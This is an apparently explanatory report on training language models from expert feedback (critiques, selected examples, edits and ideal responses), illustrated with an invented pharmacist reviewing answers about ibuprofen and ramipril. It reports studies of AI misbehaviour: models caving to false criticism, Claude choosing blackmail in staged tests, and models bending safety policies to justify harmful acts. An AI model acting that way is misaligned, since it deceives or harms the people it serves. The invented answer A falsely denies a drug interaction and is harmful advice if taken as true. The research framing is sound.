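Suppose a hurried pharmacist criticises answer B, which told the patient to ask a doctor first, and wrongly writes that ibuprofen is perfectly safe with ramipril. A model that revises B to follow her critique will produce something like answer A. The scoring function would make matters worse, because it favours the revision that best follows the critique, even if the critique is false. CAFT would use the false claim itself as target text. A judge would learn to check for the wrong thing, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the feedback.

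Language models make mistakes in critiques too. For *Med-CoDE* (2025), reviewers checked 265 model-written critiques of medical answers and found about 25 of them wrong, even though the model had the correct answers to compare against.

Critiques, like any feedback, can contain errors, and Tayal and colleagues warn in their survey that training may teach a model to obey critiques indiscriminately. The risk is greatest for methods that keep feedback in the model's input during training. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), for example, trains a model to produce responses conditioned on written feedback, and such a model could learn that an objection always means it was wrong.

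Some models already give in too easily to criticism. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict the products of chemical reactions. After each answer, they told the model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers, depending on the stage of training, and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, this message lowered accuracy by 3.7 points after the first stage of training and by 9.2 points after the last, which used DPO.

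*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates a critique's power to repair wrong answers from its tendency to spoil right ones, which makes it possible to calculate when pushback does harm. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy before the critique, $k$ the chance that a correct answer stays correct and $f$ the chance that a wrong one gets fixed. Accuracy afterwards is

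$$p' = pk + (1-p)f$$

This is an improvement only if $p < f/(f + 1 - k)$. With Aneesh and colleagues' figures, the threshold is between 16% and 21%. Their model was right 28–41% of the time, so challenging its answers indiscriminately was bound to lower its accuracy. Developers have to worry more about critics who find fault with good answers as their models improve.

These tests are limited evidence about written critiques, because the message gave no reason and Aneesh and colleagues hadn't trained the model to use feedback. A pharmacist's explanation gives a model something to check, but it might also make a false objection more convincing.

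The simplest protection against unwarranted criticism is to decide whether an answer is wrong before asking anyone what is wrong with it. Zeng and colleagues told their expert to accept an action when in doubt. They also had it state whether each step mattered to the outcome, because otherwise it tended to mark every step as a mistake. *Critique-RL* (2025) reached a similar view. It found that when a critic's only reward came from the revised answers, the critic became either too timid or too aggressive, and aggressive critics turned correct answers into wrong ones.

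The refine-and-imitate method and CAFT have another defence against wrong critiques, because the finished model normally works without any. A few wrong critiques during training can still put false facts into its answers. CAFT also has its own risk, because every message in its training data that points out a mistake is followed by an admission of error. Zeng and colleagues never send such a message during evaluation, so their results don't show how a CAFT model would respond to a user who wrongly insists that it made a mistake.

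*FOSSIL* (2025) offers some evidence that training can reduce the dependence. It trained agents with written feedback in simulated environments, and their performance collapsed when the feedback became misleading or disappeared. Agents that also trained on numerical rewards and learned to predict the feedback on their own actions kept 70–80% of their performance. This supports collecting the pharmacist's score along with her critique. A developer could run a similar test on a medical model by having pharmacists raise plausible but false objections to its correct responses and counting how often the model accepts them.

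## Selected examples of good and bad responses, with reasons

The pharmacist can look through a large batch of the model's answers and pick out only the clearest successes and failures, instead of criticising every answer she is given. She then writes a sentence or two on why each one she picked is good or bad. These exemplars show a model what to do or what to avoid.

A rater has to score whatever answers come up, but the pharmacist can skip the mediocre ones, which are often the hardest to judge. She also doesn't have to write an answer herself, as she would for an ideal response. But she has to read many answers that she won't keep. If reading an answer takes one minute and she keeps one in ten, each example takes ten minutes of reading before she starts on the reason. She can also choose only from what the model has written, so if none of its answers to the ramipril question mentions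 paracetamol, she can't select an example that does.

### How developers use the examples

Few-shot prompting takes fewer resources than any other use of selected examples. The developer puts several examples in the prompt before the user's question, and the model tends to respond in the same manner, with no change to its parameters. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) worked with clinicians to choose examples for a Google model. They typically used five question-and-answer pairs for patients' questions, but three or fewer for questions about research abstracts, because the abstracts took up much of the prompt.

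Examples can also go into a grader's prompt. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) found that models judged trial reports more accurately when given more examples, and better still when the examples included explanations. With a single example, a human-written explanation worked better than a model-generated one, but the best results came from five examples with model-generated explanations.

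The developer can also fine-tune the policy on the good examples, and it helps that the model wrote them itself. *ExPO* (2025) argues that a good training example should already be fairly likely under the current policy and should lead towards the correct answer. A good answer from the model's own output meets the first condition, but an ideal response that an expert writes from scratch may be very unlike anything the model would produce.

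A good and a bad answer to the same question can also serve as a preference pair. It should be clearer which answer is better in these pairs than in randomly chosen ones, but training on them doesn't use the pharmacist's reasons.

Finally, examples can illustrate a behaviour guide, a document that describes how a model should respond. OpenAI's Model Spec sets compliant and non-compliant responses side by side, as *SpecEval* (2025) also notes. OpenAI drew on input from domain experts for the first draft, according to its *Introducing the Model Spec*. That draft (OpenAI, 2024) explains that rules aren't the right tool for many conflicts. For example, when a user asks for code without further instructions, the model could add a chatty explanation or provide only code that runs. A pair of answers can show which one OpenAI prefers. The reason shows when the preference applies, since bare code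 may suit a program that will run it but not a student who wants to understand it.

OpenAI's account of its mental-health work gives similar examples. In one, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model replies that no outside force can do this, offers a calming exercise and suggests people to contact. OpenAI introduces the example by explaining that it teaches its models to respond safely and with empathy, without affirming ungrounded beliefs. Without that explanation, a reader might think the calming exercise was the main point.

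Examples can also reveal faults in a grader's instructions. For a test based on the Model Spec, OpenAI wrote hypothetical responses, had people label them as compliant or non-compliant, and checked whether grading with each draft rubric produced the same labels. A pharmacist's examples could be used the same way. If a grader following the rubric passes answer A, which wrongly says that ibuprofen doesn't interact with ramipril, the developer knows the rubric needs revision.

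### Med-PaLM's 65 examples

In an early example, clinicians supplied and filtered a very small training set for Singhal and colleagues' Med-PaLM. The model was built from Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google had trained to follow general instructions. Flan-PaLM did well on medical exam questions, but its answers to patients' questions had serious gaps, even with examples in the prompt.

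For *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (preprint 2022), five clinicians in the US and UK wrote answers to questions sampled at random from three collections of health questions. The clinicians then removed the question-answer pairs they considered poor examples, generally because they couldn't write an ideal answer, for instance when the information needed wasn't known. The preprint reports that 40 examples remained, while the final paper reports 65. The process therefore combined writing and selecting, and it produced only good examples.

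Fine-tuning all of Flan-PaLM would have been expensive, so the team used a method that they called instruction prompt tuning. It trains a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors that the model reads as if they were tokens, although they needn't match any real words. With $P$ for the soft prompt, $x$ for the written instructions, any worked examples and the question, and $y$ for the clinician's answer, the loss is

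$$L(P) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid P, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the SFT loss with $P$ added to the context. Training starts with random values for $P$ and updates only $P$. If the soft prompt had 100 vectors of 10,000 numbers each (invented sizes), training would adjust one million numbers and leave the model's 540 billion parameters unchanged.

Another panel of nine clinicians judged answers to 140 new questions without knowing who or what had written them. Five people with no medical background also judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers in each category.

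| Judgment | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Omits important information | 47.6 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |
| Contains information that is wrong for some group of patients | 7.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Helpful, according to lay judges | 60.6 | 80.3 | 91.1 |

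These are big improvements for so few examples. The exception is incorrect content, which increased. Singhal and colleagues suggest this may be because Med-PaLM had learned to write more detailed answers, which omit less but have more room for errors. The increase is only about four answers out of 140, so it could be due to chance. The gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians on this measure is much larger, at about 24 answers.

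Only one clinician judged each answer, so the study couldn't measure how much the clinicians agreed. It also doesn't show what their filtering contributed. To test that, Singhal and colleagues would have needed to train a second model on the unfiltered answers. Training a third model on answers by general annotators would have shown whether medical expertise mattered.

Google's next model, Med-PaLM 2, scored 85% on medical exam questions, according to *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025). *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* attributes Med-PaLM 2's progress to a stronger underlying model, adaptation to medicine and better prompting, so the score isn't evidence about exemplars.

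### Why a label isn't enough

Suppose the pharmacist keeps answer A as a bad example and answer C as a good one. Their full texts, both invented, are:

- Answer A: "Yes, that's fine. Ibuprofen does not interact with ramipril. Take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, with food."
- Answer C: "I'm sorry to hear about your back. Please ask your pharmacist before you take ibuprofen, because it can make ramipril work less well. It can also harm your kidneys, especially if you are dehydrated. Try paracetamol first if you can take it."

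The answers differ in at least four ways, and a model could learn a different lesson from each. The last column shows how each lesson would affect the answer to "Can I take paracetamol with ramipril?", for which a short yes is right for most people.

| Difference | Possible lesson | Effect on the paracetamol answer |
|---|---|---|
| C has 42 words and A has 24 | Write longer answers | A correct yes with unnecessary detail |
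| C is sympathetic and A is brisk | Begin with sympathy | An apology, then a correct yes |
| C warns about the kidneys | Warn about the kidneys | A needless alarm |
| A denies a real interaction | Check whether the medicines interact | A short, correct yes |

More pairs would help only if they broke the pattern, for example by including a good answer that was short and brisk. The pharmacist can resolve the ambiguity in one sentence: "A is bad because it denies an interaction that exists, and it would still be bad if it were longer and kinder." If the training method can't use that sentence directly, the developer can still use it to choose more pairs that differ only in accuracy.

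Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, demonstrated this ambiguity by training two copies of a small Llama model on identical conversations in which an assistant stated preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. This difference in reasons led the first copy to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second to agree more often with pro-American political positions.

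The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents had to explicitly connect the value to the preference, and that having both appear together wasn't enough. The pharmacist should therefore write that answer A is unsafe because it denies a real interaction. A general note that patient safety matters would probably teach the model less.

### Experiments with and without reasons

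The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in staged scenarios that gave it a motive and an opportunity. They had Claude respond to many similar scenarios and used a language model to select about 10,000 responses in which it behaved well. Fine-tuning on these responses reduced harmful behaviour from 22% to 15%.

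The team then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, and removed those instructions before training. In the new responses, Claude more often explained the ethical reasons for its good behaviour. Fine-tuning on them reduced harmful behaviour to about 3%. Claude did the right thing in both sets of responses, so the explanations probably account for much of the difference in results. The team repeated some of the tests with exactly 8,000 responses in each set and got similar results. However, the instructions were meant to improve the responses generally, so the sets may have differed in other ways too.

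Another dataset contained Claude's advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the staged scenarios. Claude finished each response by rewriting it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. When the team skipped this step, harmful behaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. Claude wrote all of these responses and explanations, and the study didn't test whether human experts' examples would have the same effect.

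Those explanations were part of the responses, like the words "because it can make ramipril work less well" in answer C. A pharmacist's note on why C is a good answer is written for the developer, not the patient. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, studied notes more like hers, although a language model wrote them. They put either a quality label, from "low" to "high", or a critique of one or two sentences in front of training documents on mathematics and programming. They then trained models with 7.5 billion parameters on a large mixture of texts that included these documents. At test time, they gave each model a prefix describing good work.

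The model trained without notes averaged 49.6 on eight benchmarks, compared with 53.1 for the model trained with labels and 55.7 for the one trained with critiques. Labels clearly helped, but the advantage of critiques over labels came mostly from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Without GSM8K, the averages are 54.7 for labels and 55.2 for critiques. For supervised fine-tuning, the reported comparison used only labels, which improved on ordinary training by 0.8 to 1.7 points.

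There is less evidence about reasons that human experts helped to write. Singhal and colleagues worked with clinicians to add step-by-step reasoning to the examples in Flan-PaLM's prompt, but this didn't improve accuracy on any of three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. We can't infer much from this result about the pharmacist's notes, because they explain what makes one answer better than another, whereas step-by-step reasoning shows how to reach an answer.

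A longer explanation might help only because it contains more text, so Li and colleagues controlled for length in an experiment on behaviour guides. They compared five rules alone with two longer versions of equal length, one that explained the reasons behind the rules and one that added more detailed rules. They measured how often models twisted their own safety policies to justify a harmful action. For one model the rate was 20% with the five rules alone, 12% with more rules and 2% with reasons. For the other it was 6%, 2% and 0%.

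#### When the examples contradict the reasons

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that a few examples can cancel out a lot of explanation. The models in the study chose crews for trading ships. One model first trained on documents about following a charter of rules, and another on documents about maximising profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

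The team then replaced 164 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though the charter documents had contained 190 million tokens, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer can't check what a model has learned just by asking it.

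This result is understandable because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so only the 164 conflicting ones distinguished between them. In a set of 500 exemplars, 2% would be ten. If a pharmacist carelessly files ten answers like A under "good", and the rest of her examples don't test for interactions, those ten could matter more than everything she has written about checking for interactions.

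Reasons also worked less well for rules that the examples never illustrated. In another test, the fine-tuning examples all followed the charter but covered only five of its seven rules. The larger model followed the other two rules 53% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents and 19% if it hadn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the team replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two rules with descriptions. If the pharmacist wants the model to ask about kidney disease, she should therefore both find an answer that does so and explain why it matters.

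### Using bad examples

*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that during one critical phase of training, each additional bad example could raise accuracy ten times as much as an additional good one. The model learned much more from plausible but incorrect answers than from other bad answers. By that finding, answer A is a more useful bad example than answer D, the flat refusal to give medical advice.

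The training method has to push the model away from the bad example. Ordinary SFT on answer A would make the false claim more likely. DPO lowers the probability of answer A relative to answer C, but it does this to the whole answer, including the correct dose.

Cui and colleagues' method lets a developer include bad text in SFT. The developer could put a prefix such as "Wrongly rules out an interaction, but the dose is correct" before answer A and apply the usual SFT loss. The model then learns to produce similar text after similar prefixes. In use, the developer supplies a prefix that describes a good answer instead. Without a prefix at test time, Cui and colleagues' models did about as well as ordinary ones, so the benefit depended on the prefix. Their benchmarks also didn't measure how often a model repeated the faults in its low-quality training text, which is what a developer of a medical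 model would most need to know.

A bad example in a prompt can also lead the model to repeat it, as happened with the failed tool calls in *Feedback That Backfires*. A developer who shows answer A to the policy as a warning should therefore check whether its false claim becomes more common. Showing answer A to a grader is safer, since the grader judges answers to patients rather than writing them.

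Some evidence suggests that training on descriptions of bad behaviour has a broader effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a baseline model with one trained on documents about aligned AI behaviour and another trained on documents about misaligned behaviour. On multiple-choice questions about fictional AI systems with an opportunity to misbehave, the model trained on aligned behaviour did better than the baseline, and the model trained on misaligned behaviour did worse. The differences were smaller than in the earlier study that OpenAI was following up.

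### Choosing a representative set

Experts can choose examples that are each excellent but make a poor collection. Med-PaLM's clinicians removed questions they couldn't write an ideal answer to, including some that nobody knew enough to answer. Each removal seems sensible, but together they leave the model with few examples of how to admit uncertainty. The clinicians could have kept some of those questions and written answers that explained what isn't known.

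The clinicians' backgrounds can also limit the range of examples they select. Only a few clinicians in the US and UK selected the examples for Singhal and colleagues, who therefore suggest studying how the choice changes with clinicians' specialism, location and experience.

Examples can also resemble the test too closely. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, according to Kutasov and colleagues. Likewise, fifty examples about painkillers and blood-pressure tablets might fix the ramipril answer without helping the model detect a dangerous combination of antidepressants.

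Surface features are easier to check, because a developer can compare the lengths, openings and formats of the good and bad examples before training on them. If nearly all the good ones are long and begin with sympathy, the pharmacist can look for correct answers that are short and blunt, and for kind, detailed answers that contain a serious mistake.

The developer also needs to decide how to handle borderline answers, which the pharmacist has so far been free to skip. Clear cases are enough to show a grader that answer A is bad and answer C is good, but not whether to pass answer B, which sends the patient to a doctor or pharmacist without mentioning the kidneys or paracetamol. If the grader has to make that decision thousands of times, a few borderline examples with the pharmacist's reasons may be more useful than another dozen obvious ones.

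## Expert corrections of model responses

When none of the model's answers is good enough to keep as an example, an expert can correct a flawed one. In answer A, the pharmacist would replace the false assurance about ramipril and leave the dose unchanged.

This one edit gives the developer three things:

- a target text for SFT
- a preference pair, with the corrected answer above the original
- the location of the error, which a program can find by comparing the two versions

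No other single form of feedback provides all three, but the edit leaves out her reasons. A developer can see that she removed "does not interact", but not whether she thought it false or just too blunt, so it helps to collect a critique as well.

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) argues that comparing two responses is less informative when they differ in many ways, as answers A and C do, or when both are bad. Answer A and its correction have the same dose and brisk tone, so a model has fewer wrong lessons to learn from them.

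DPO suits such pairs well. If the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ are identical before token $k$, all the earlier terms in the loss cancel, because the model is predicting the same tokens from the same context:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \sum_{t \geq k} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t \geq k} \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

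Here $y_{w,<t}$ is the part of the preferred response before token $t$. If the expert's first change comes at token 200, the terms for the first 199 tokens cancel, so those tokens have no effect on this loss, though they do affect the SFT loss. Unchanged words after the first change don't cancel exactly, because they follow different text in the two versions.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used edits as preference data. It ranked an edited response above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one, which gives three pairs instead of one. If the pharmacist prefers answer B to answer A and then adds information about the kidneys and paracetamol to B, a reward model can learn that B is better than A and that the edited B is better than the original B.

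Meta's annotators also edited messages while teaching the model to use tools such as a search engine. They compared two possible messages at each step and edited one if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message. Without the edit, a bad search query could have spoiled the rest of the conversation. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples of tool use so that annotators would have less to edit.

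Ranking edits in this way assumes that they always improve a response. At the chip company NVIDIA, whether edits improved responses depended on who the editors were and on their incentives.

### Feedback and edits in HelpSteer3

For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected written assessments of model responses and then had people edit the responses based on those assessments. This dataset is separate from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the collection of comparisons that Hong and colleagues used to train judges.

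More than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries took part. Those working on science and coding tasks needed relevant qualifications, such as a related degree or experience as a software engineer. Annotators could look things up online but not use language models.

The work went through four steps:

1. Three to five annotators each wrote 2–10 sentences about a response, beginning with a fixed phrase that rated it from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful".
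2. The team kept the three assessments that agreed most.
3. A separate pool of annotators edited the response to follow the assessments and wrote a summary of their changes.
4. A language model compared the summary with each assessment, and the team dropped any assessment that the editor had apparently ignored.

This produced 81,642 responses with feedback and 14,461 with edits. Wang and colleagues count more than half of both datasets as specialist work, but they include all work in languages other than English. Science and coding make up only about a third. A degree is also a less demanding requirement than years of professional practice, and the project had no separate categories for medicine or law.

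The team didn't send out responses for correction if most annotators had rated them either perfectly helpful or not helpful. The perfect ones had nothing useful to change, and the unhelpful ones needed rewriting from scratch. Corrections therefore suit middling answers, which an expert looking for clear examples would skip.

#### Editors who ignored the feedback

Early in the project, many editors ignored the assessments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. One response explained "tourism marriage" in eight points, and an assessor complained that the point about unique experiences was too generic. A good edit only removed that point, while a bad one also deleted a point about the local economy and added advice on vendor prices and legal paperwork.

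Wang and colleagues inspected some of these disagreements and found that the assessors were right much more often than the editors. They attributed this to incentives, since an editor who admits to a serious fault has to fix it, while an assessor only has to mention it. Bad edits shortened responses by an average of 122 characters, whereas good edits lengthened them by about 33, probably because deleting text is less work than writing it.

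A pharmacist who both finds and fixes errors would have an incentive to overlook the ones that are hard to fix, especially if the developer paid her a flat rate per response. Giving the two jobs to different people helps, but the developer must then pay more people to read each response.

### Why the trained editor copied its input

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a feedback model and an edit model. They trained the feedback model to write assessments like those of the annotators, and the edit model to produce the edited response from the user's prompt, the original response and up to three assessments. In use, another model writes a draft, the feedback model assesses it and the edit model revises it.

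After SFT alone, the edit model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the feedback described clear faults. The human editors hadn't done this. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was the SFT loss, which counts each token separately. If the editor changed 20 of the 300 tokens in an edited response, the other 280 terms in the loss, or 93%, reward the model for copying.

The imbalance is even greater at the points where the model has to stop copying. If the 20 new tokens form two passages, the model must depart from the original only twice, but it must continue copying 280 times. The odds against a departure at any given point are therefore 140 to 1. Even if the feedback makes a departure 50 times as likely at the right place, copying still has a probability of about 74%. The team generated edits by always taking the most probable token, so a model with these odds would copy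 straight past the error. (The numbers are invented, and a real model may learn to use the feedback better than this.)

The remedy was to judge each edit as a whole. The team took 3,274 responses on general and scientific topics for which it had both a good edit and a bad one from an editor who had ignored the feedback. It made two preference pairs from each response:

- the good edit above the bad edit
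- the good edit above an exact copy of the original

Wang and colleagues used these pairs to train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, then trained the edit model by RL against it. The RL algorithm generated four edits at a time and compared each one's reward with the average of the other three. Copying all 300 tokens no longer earned the model partial credit for the 280 that should have stayed, and after RL it stopped returning responses unchanged.

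Both kinds of pair were probably necessary. If every rejected edit had been a copy, the reward model could have learned that any change is an improvement. It learned from the bad edits that a change also has to follow the feedback. However, "good" here means only that an edit follows the feedback, even when the feedback is wrong.

### How much the feedback and edit models helped

The team tested its system on three public benchmarks, each of which uses a version of GPT-4 to judge responses. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct ("Nemotron") wrote the drafts for all the results in the table.

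| System | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Trained feedback model and edit model | 9.16 | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| The same, without RL | 9.12 | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Edit model trained without feedback or RL | 9.14 | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Trained feedback model, with Nemotron as editor | 8.94 | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| Nemotron as both critic and editor | 9.11 | 64.6 | 84.6 |

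The full system did best on Arena Hard, which has the most difficult prompts, but every other form of editing beat it on AlpacaEval. Wang and colleagues argue that simple questions don't need feedback, and that RL lowered the AlpacaEval score because the benchmark penalizes length. The gains on Arena Hard are small compared with the margin of error, which is about 1.5 points for each score. RL clearly stopped the copying, but its 0.6-point gain could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the drafts, because feedback and editing then raised the Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 74.8.

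The best result came from generating far more text. The system wrote eight drafts for each prompt and gave each draft 16 pieces of feedback, and a reward model chose the best edited response. Many of the feedback model's comments only described a draft, so the team favoured those containing words such as "however", "lack" and "but". This setup scored 91.0 on Arena Hard, compared with 88.5 for choosing the best of 16 unedited drafts. Using a newer model for the final choice raised the score to 92.7, which Wang and colleagues reported as the highest on the benchmark as of 5 March 2025. DeepSeek R1 had 92.3 at the time and OpenAI's o1-preview had 90.4.

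The team also asked in-house annotators to compare the system's responses with Nemotron's on 50 general prompts, rather than professional questions. On the 44 prompts that gave usable results, the system's response was better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If the two systems were equally good, a split between wins and losses at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

The feedback and edit models don't change the policy itself, and running them takes extra time. Wang and colleagues therefore used the full system to write responses to about 22,000 prompts and fine-tuned ordinary models on the results. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard. But Nemotron had written the drafts, so Llama was also learning from a stronger model. Nemotron gained only 3.4 points from the same training, and that gain is a better estimate of what feedback, editing and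 selection added. None of these tests compared edits by qualified people with edits by general annotators.

### What professional writers change

Chakrabarty and colleagues gave experts more freedom than NVIDIA gave its editors. They hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to find and fix whatever they disliked in 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the paragraphs under instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The writers made 8,035 edits. They earned $100 per batch of 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours, so each edit cost roughly 50 cents.

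In a pilot study, eight writers described faults in their own words, using 50 different labels. The researchers merged these into seven categories, and only 10 of the 8,035 edits in the main study didn't fit any of them.

| Category | Share of edits | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice or phrasing | 28% | "seemed to hover" became "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | A long sentence about a drunk man became several short ones |
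| Unnecessary exposition | 18% | An expressway lost its description as "a concrete behemoth" |
| Cliché | 17% | Loneliness "like a heavy blanket" became "Her mother would never come back" |
| Purple prose | the remaining 17% in total | Sobs from a "deep well of unspoken expectations" became "She cried" |
| Lack of specific detail | | A doctor's vague "fall from grace" became a list of the injuries he treated |
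| Inconsistent tense | | "began to drift" became "drifted" |

The three models had similar faults in similar proportions, and the writers' scores showed no significant difference in quality between them. The scores varied widely between writers: one gave a median of 7 out of 10 and another a median of 2. Edits avoid this problem because they don't use a scale, but people differ in how much they edit. Three writers who worked on the same 50 paragraphs averaged 9.4, 6.3 and 6.0 edits per paragraph.

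Those three agreed fairly well on which passages had problems, with an overlap of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell to 0.23 when a match also required the same category of problem. All three objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One shortened it to "The numbers stared back", another replaced it with a new image, and the third deleted it. A developer could be fairly confident that the phrase was bad, but the SFT target would depend on which writer had edited it.

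#### Letting the models edit themselves

Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested whether models could edit like the writers. They prompted each model with some of the writers' edits and asked it to find and rewrite the faults in its own paragraphs. The overlap between the passages chosen by the best models and those chosen by the writers was 0.46, and giving the models 25 examples worked no better than giving them five.

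Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs without knowing which was which, and none of them saw a paragraph they had worked on before. The writer-edited version had an average rank of 1.5, the model-edited version 2.0 and the original 2.5. The writer's edit came first 65% of the time. Professional edits therefore usually improve the text, but a developer who ranks every edit above its original will put some pairs in the wrong order.

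For half the paragraphs, the model rewrote passages that a writer had marked, and for the other half it found the passages itself. The model-edited versions had an average rank of 1.99 in both cases. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in rewriting, not in finding the faults. The models could simplify ornate prose but were bad at adding detail. When asked to make one description more specific, a model added "his face a topographic map of the city's corruption and neglect".

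The opposite may be true for medical answers. Once someone has pointed out that "does not interact with ramipril" is false, almost any model can write a better sentence, but a model that has learned the false claim won't mark it as an error. The pharmacist's edit is then most valuable for showing where the error is, and she could save time by marking the false sentence and letting a model rewrite it for her approval.

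The experiment also doesn't show how much the writers' edits helped, because every model editor had them in its prompt. Chakrabarty and colleagues left fine-tuning on the edits for later work. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) takes up the related idea of using edits to build a reward for good writing.

### Revising drafts in 25 fields

The creative writers mostly replaced text, and only 8% of their edits were insertions. Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *DOLOMITES* that experts revising technical documents add much more. The researchers recruited 266 experts from 25 fields, including law, medicine, chemistry and music, all with formal education in their field and at least three years of work experience. They described 519 writing tasks from their jobs, such as drafting a legal opinion or a protocol for a toxicity test.

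A language model wrote sample inputs and outputs for each task, based on documents from the web. The expert who had described the task chose the most plausible of four samples and corrected it. To speed up the work, the experts also saw the source passages and a language model's critique, and they had to fix any fault listed in the critique if they considered it valid. This produced 1,857 examples, which Malaviya and colleagues used to test models, not to train them.

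The corrections made the examples about 50% longer on average. Malaviya and colleagues checked 100 of them and found that the experts had:

- added facts in 88
- changed the style in 76
- updated facts in 65
- reorganised the text in 23
- deleted facts in 20

The experts had rated most of the drafts as probably or definitely correct before correcting them, so it is surprising that so many corrected examples contained updated facts. The experts may have found errors only when they had to work through the text line by line, which would be a good reason to ask for corrections instead of scores. But the drafts also contained invented details, and some updates may have replaced one plausible detail with another.

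Starting from a draft saves time, but it also influences the result. The model-written critique may have drawn the experts' attention to some faults and away from others. An expert is also likely to keep a draft's structure even if she would have organised the document differently, and any error she misses becomes part of the reference answer. These risks grow as drafts get better, and physicians asked to improve model answers have sometimes been unable to do so.

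## Ideal responses written by experts

A pharmacist who writes a response from scratch decides what to say first, what to ask the patient and what to leave out, without carrying over a draft's structure or mistakes. The developer then uses her response as a target for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### What the expert receives and writes

The writer receives a prompt and a guideline. For the ramipril question, the guideline might state who will read the answer, how long it should be, which reference works to rely on and when to send someone to a doctor. Some developers also give the writer a model's draft, which makes the job much more like correction.

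Some briefs are much fuller. For a study of literary imitation, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave each writer 20 excerpts from the author to imitate, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. The writers earned $75 for up to 450 words and had no time limit.

For the question about ibuprofen and ramipril, the pharmacist might write this (an invented response, using the official advice cited earlier):

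> It's best to speak to your pharmacist or doctor before you take ibuprofen. It can make ramipril work less well and raise your blood pressure. It can also harm your kidneys, especially if you are dehydrated or take a water tablet. If you can take paracetamol, it's better to try that first, at the dose on the packet. It's important not to skip your ramipril so that you can take ibuprofen. The pharmacist will need to know if you have kidney problems or take any other medicines, because that may change the advice.

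| Part of the response | The pharmacist's choice | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Please speak to your pharmacist or doctor" | The patient may stop reading after one sentence, so the instruction comes first | Begin with what to do |
| The two risks | They follow the instruction, without the terms "NSAID" or "ACE inhibitor" | Give reasons next, in everyday words |
| "dehydrated or take a water tablet" | The patient can check both | Say what makes a risk greater |
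| Paracetamol | The patient still has a sore back | Offer an alternative |
| "Don't skip your ramipril" | Some patients would think of this way round the problem | Rule out a likely misunderstanding |
| The question about kidneys and medicines | The answers matter, but the earlier advice is usable without them | Ask little, and help first |
| No dose for ibuprofen | A dose after a warning could look like permission | Withhold details that make an unsafe step easier |

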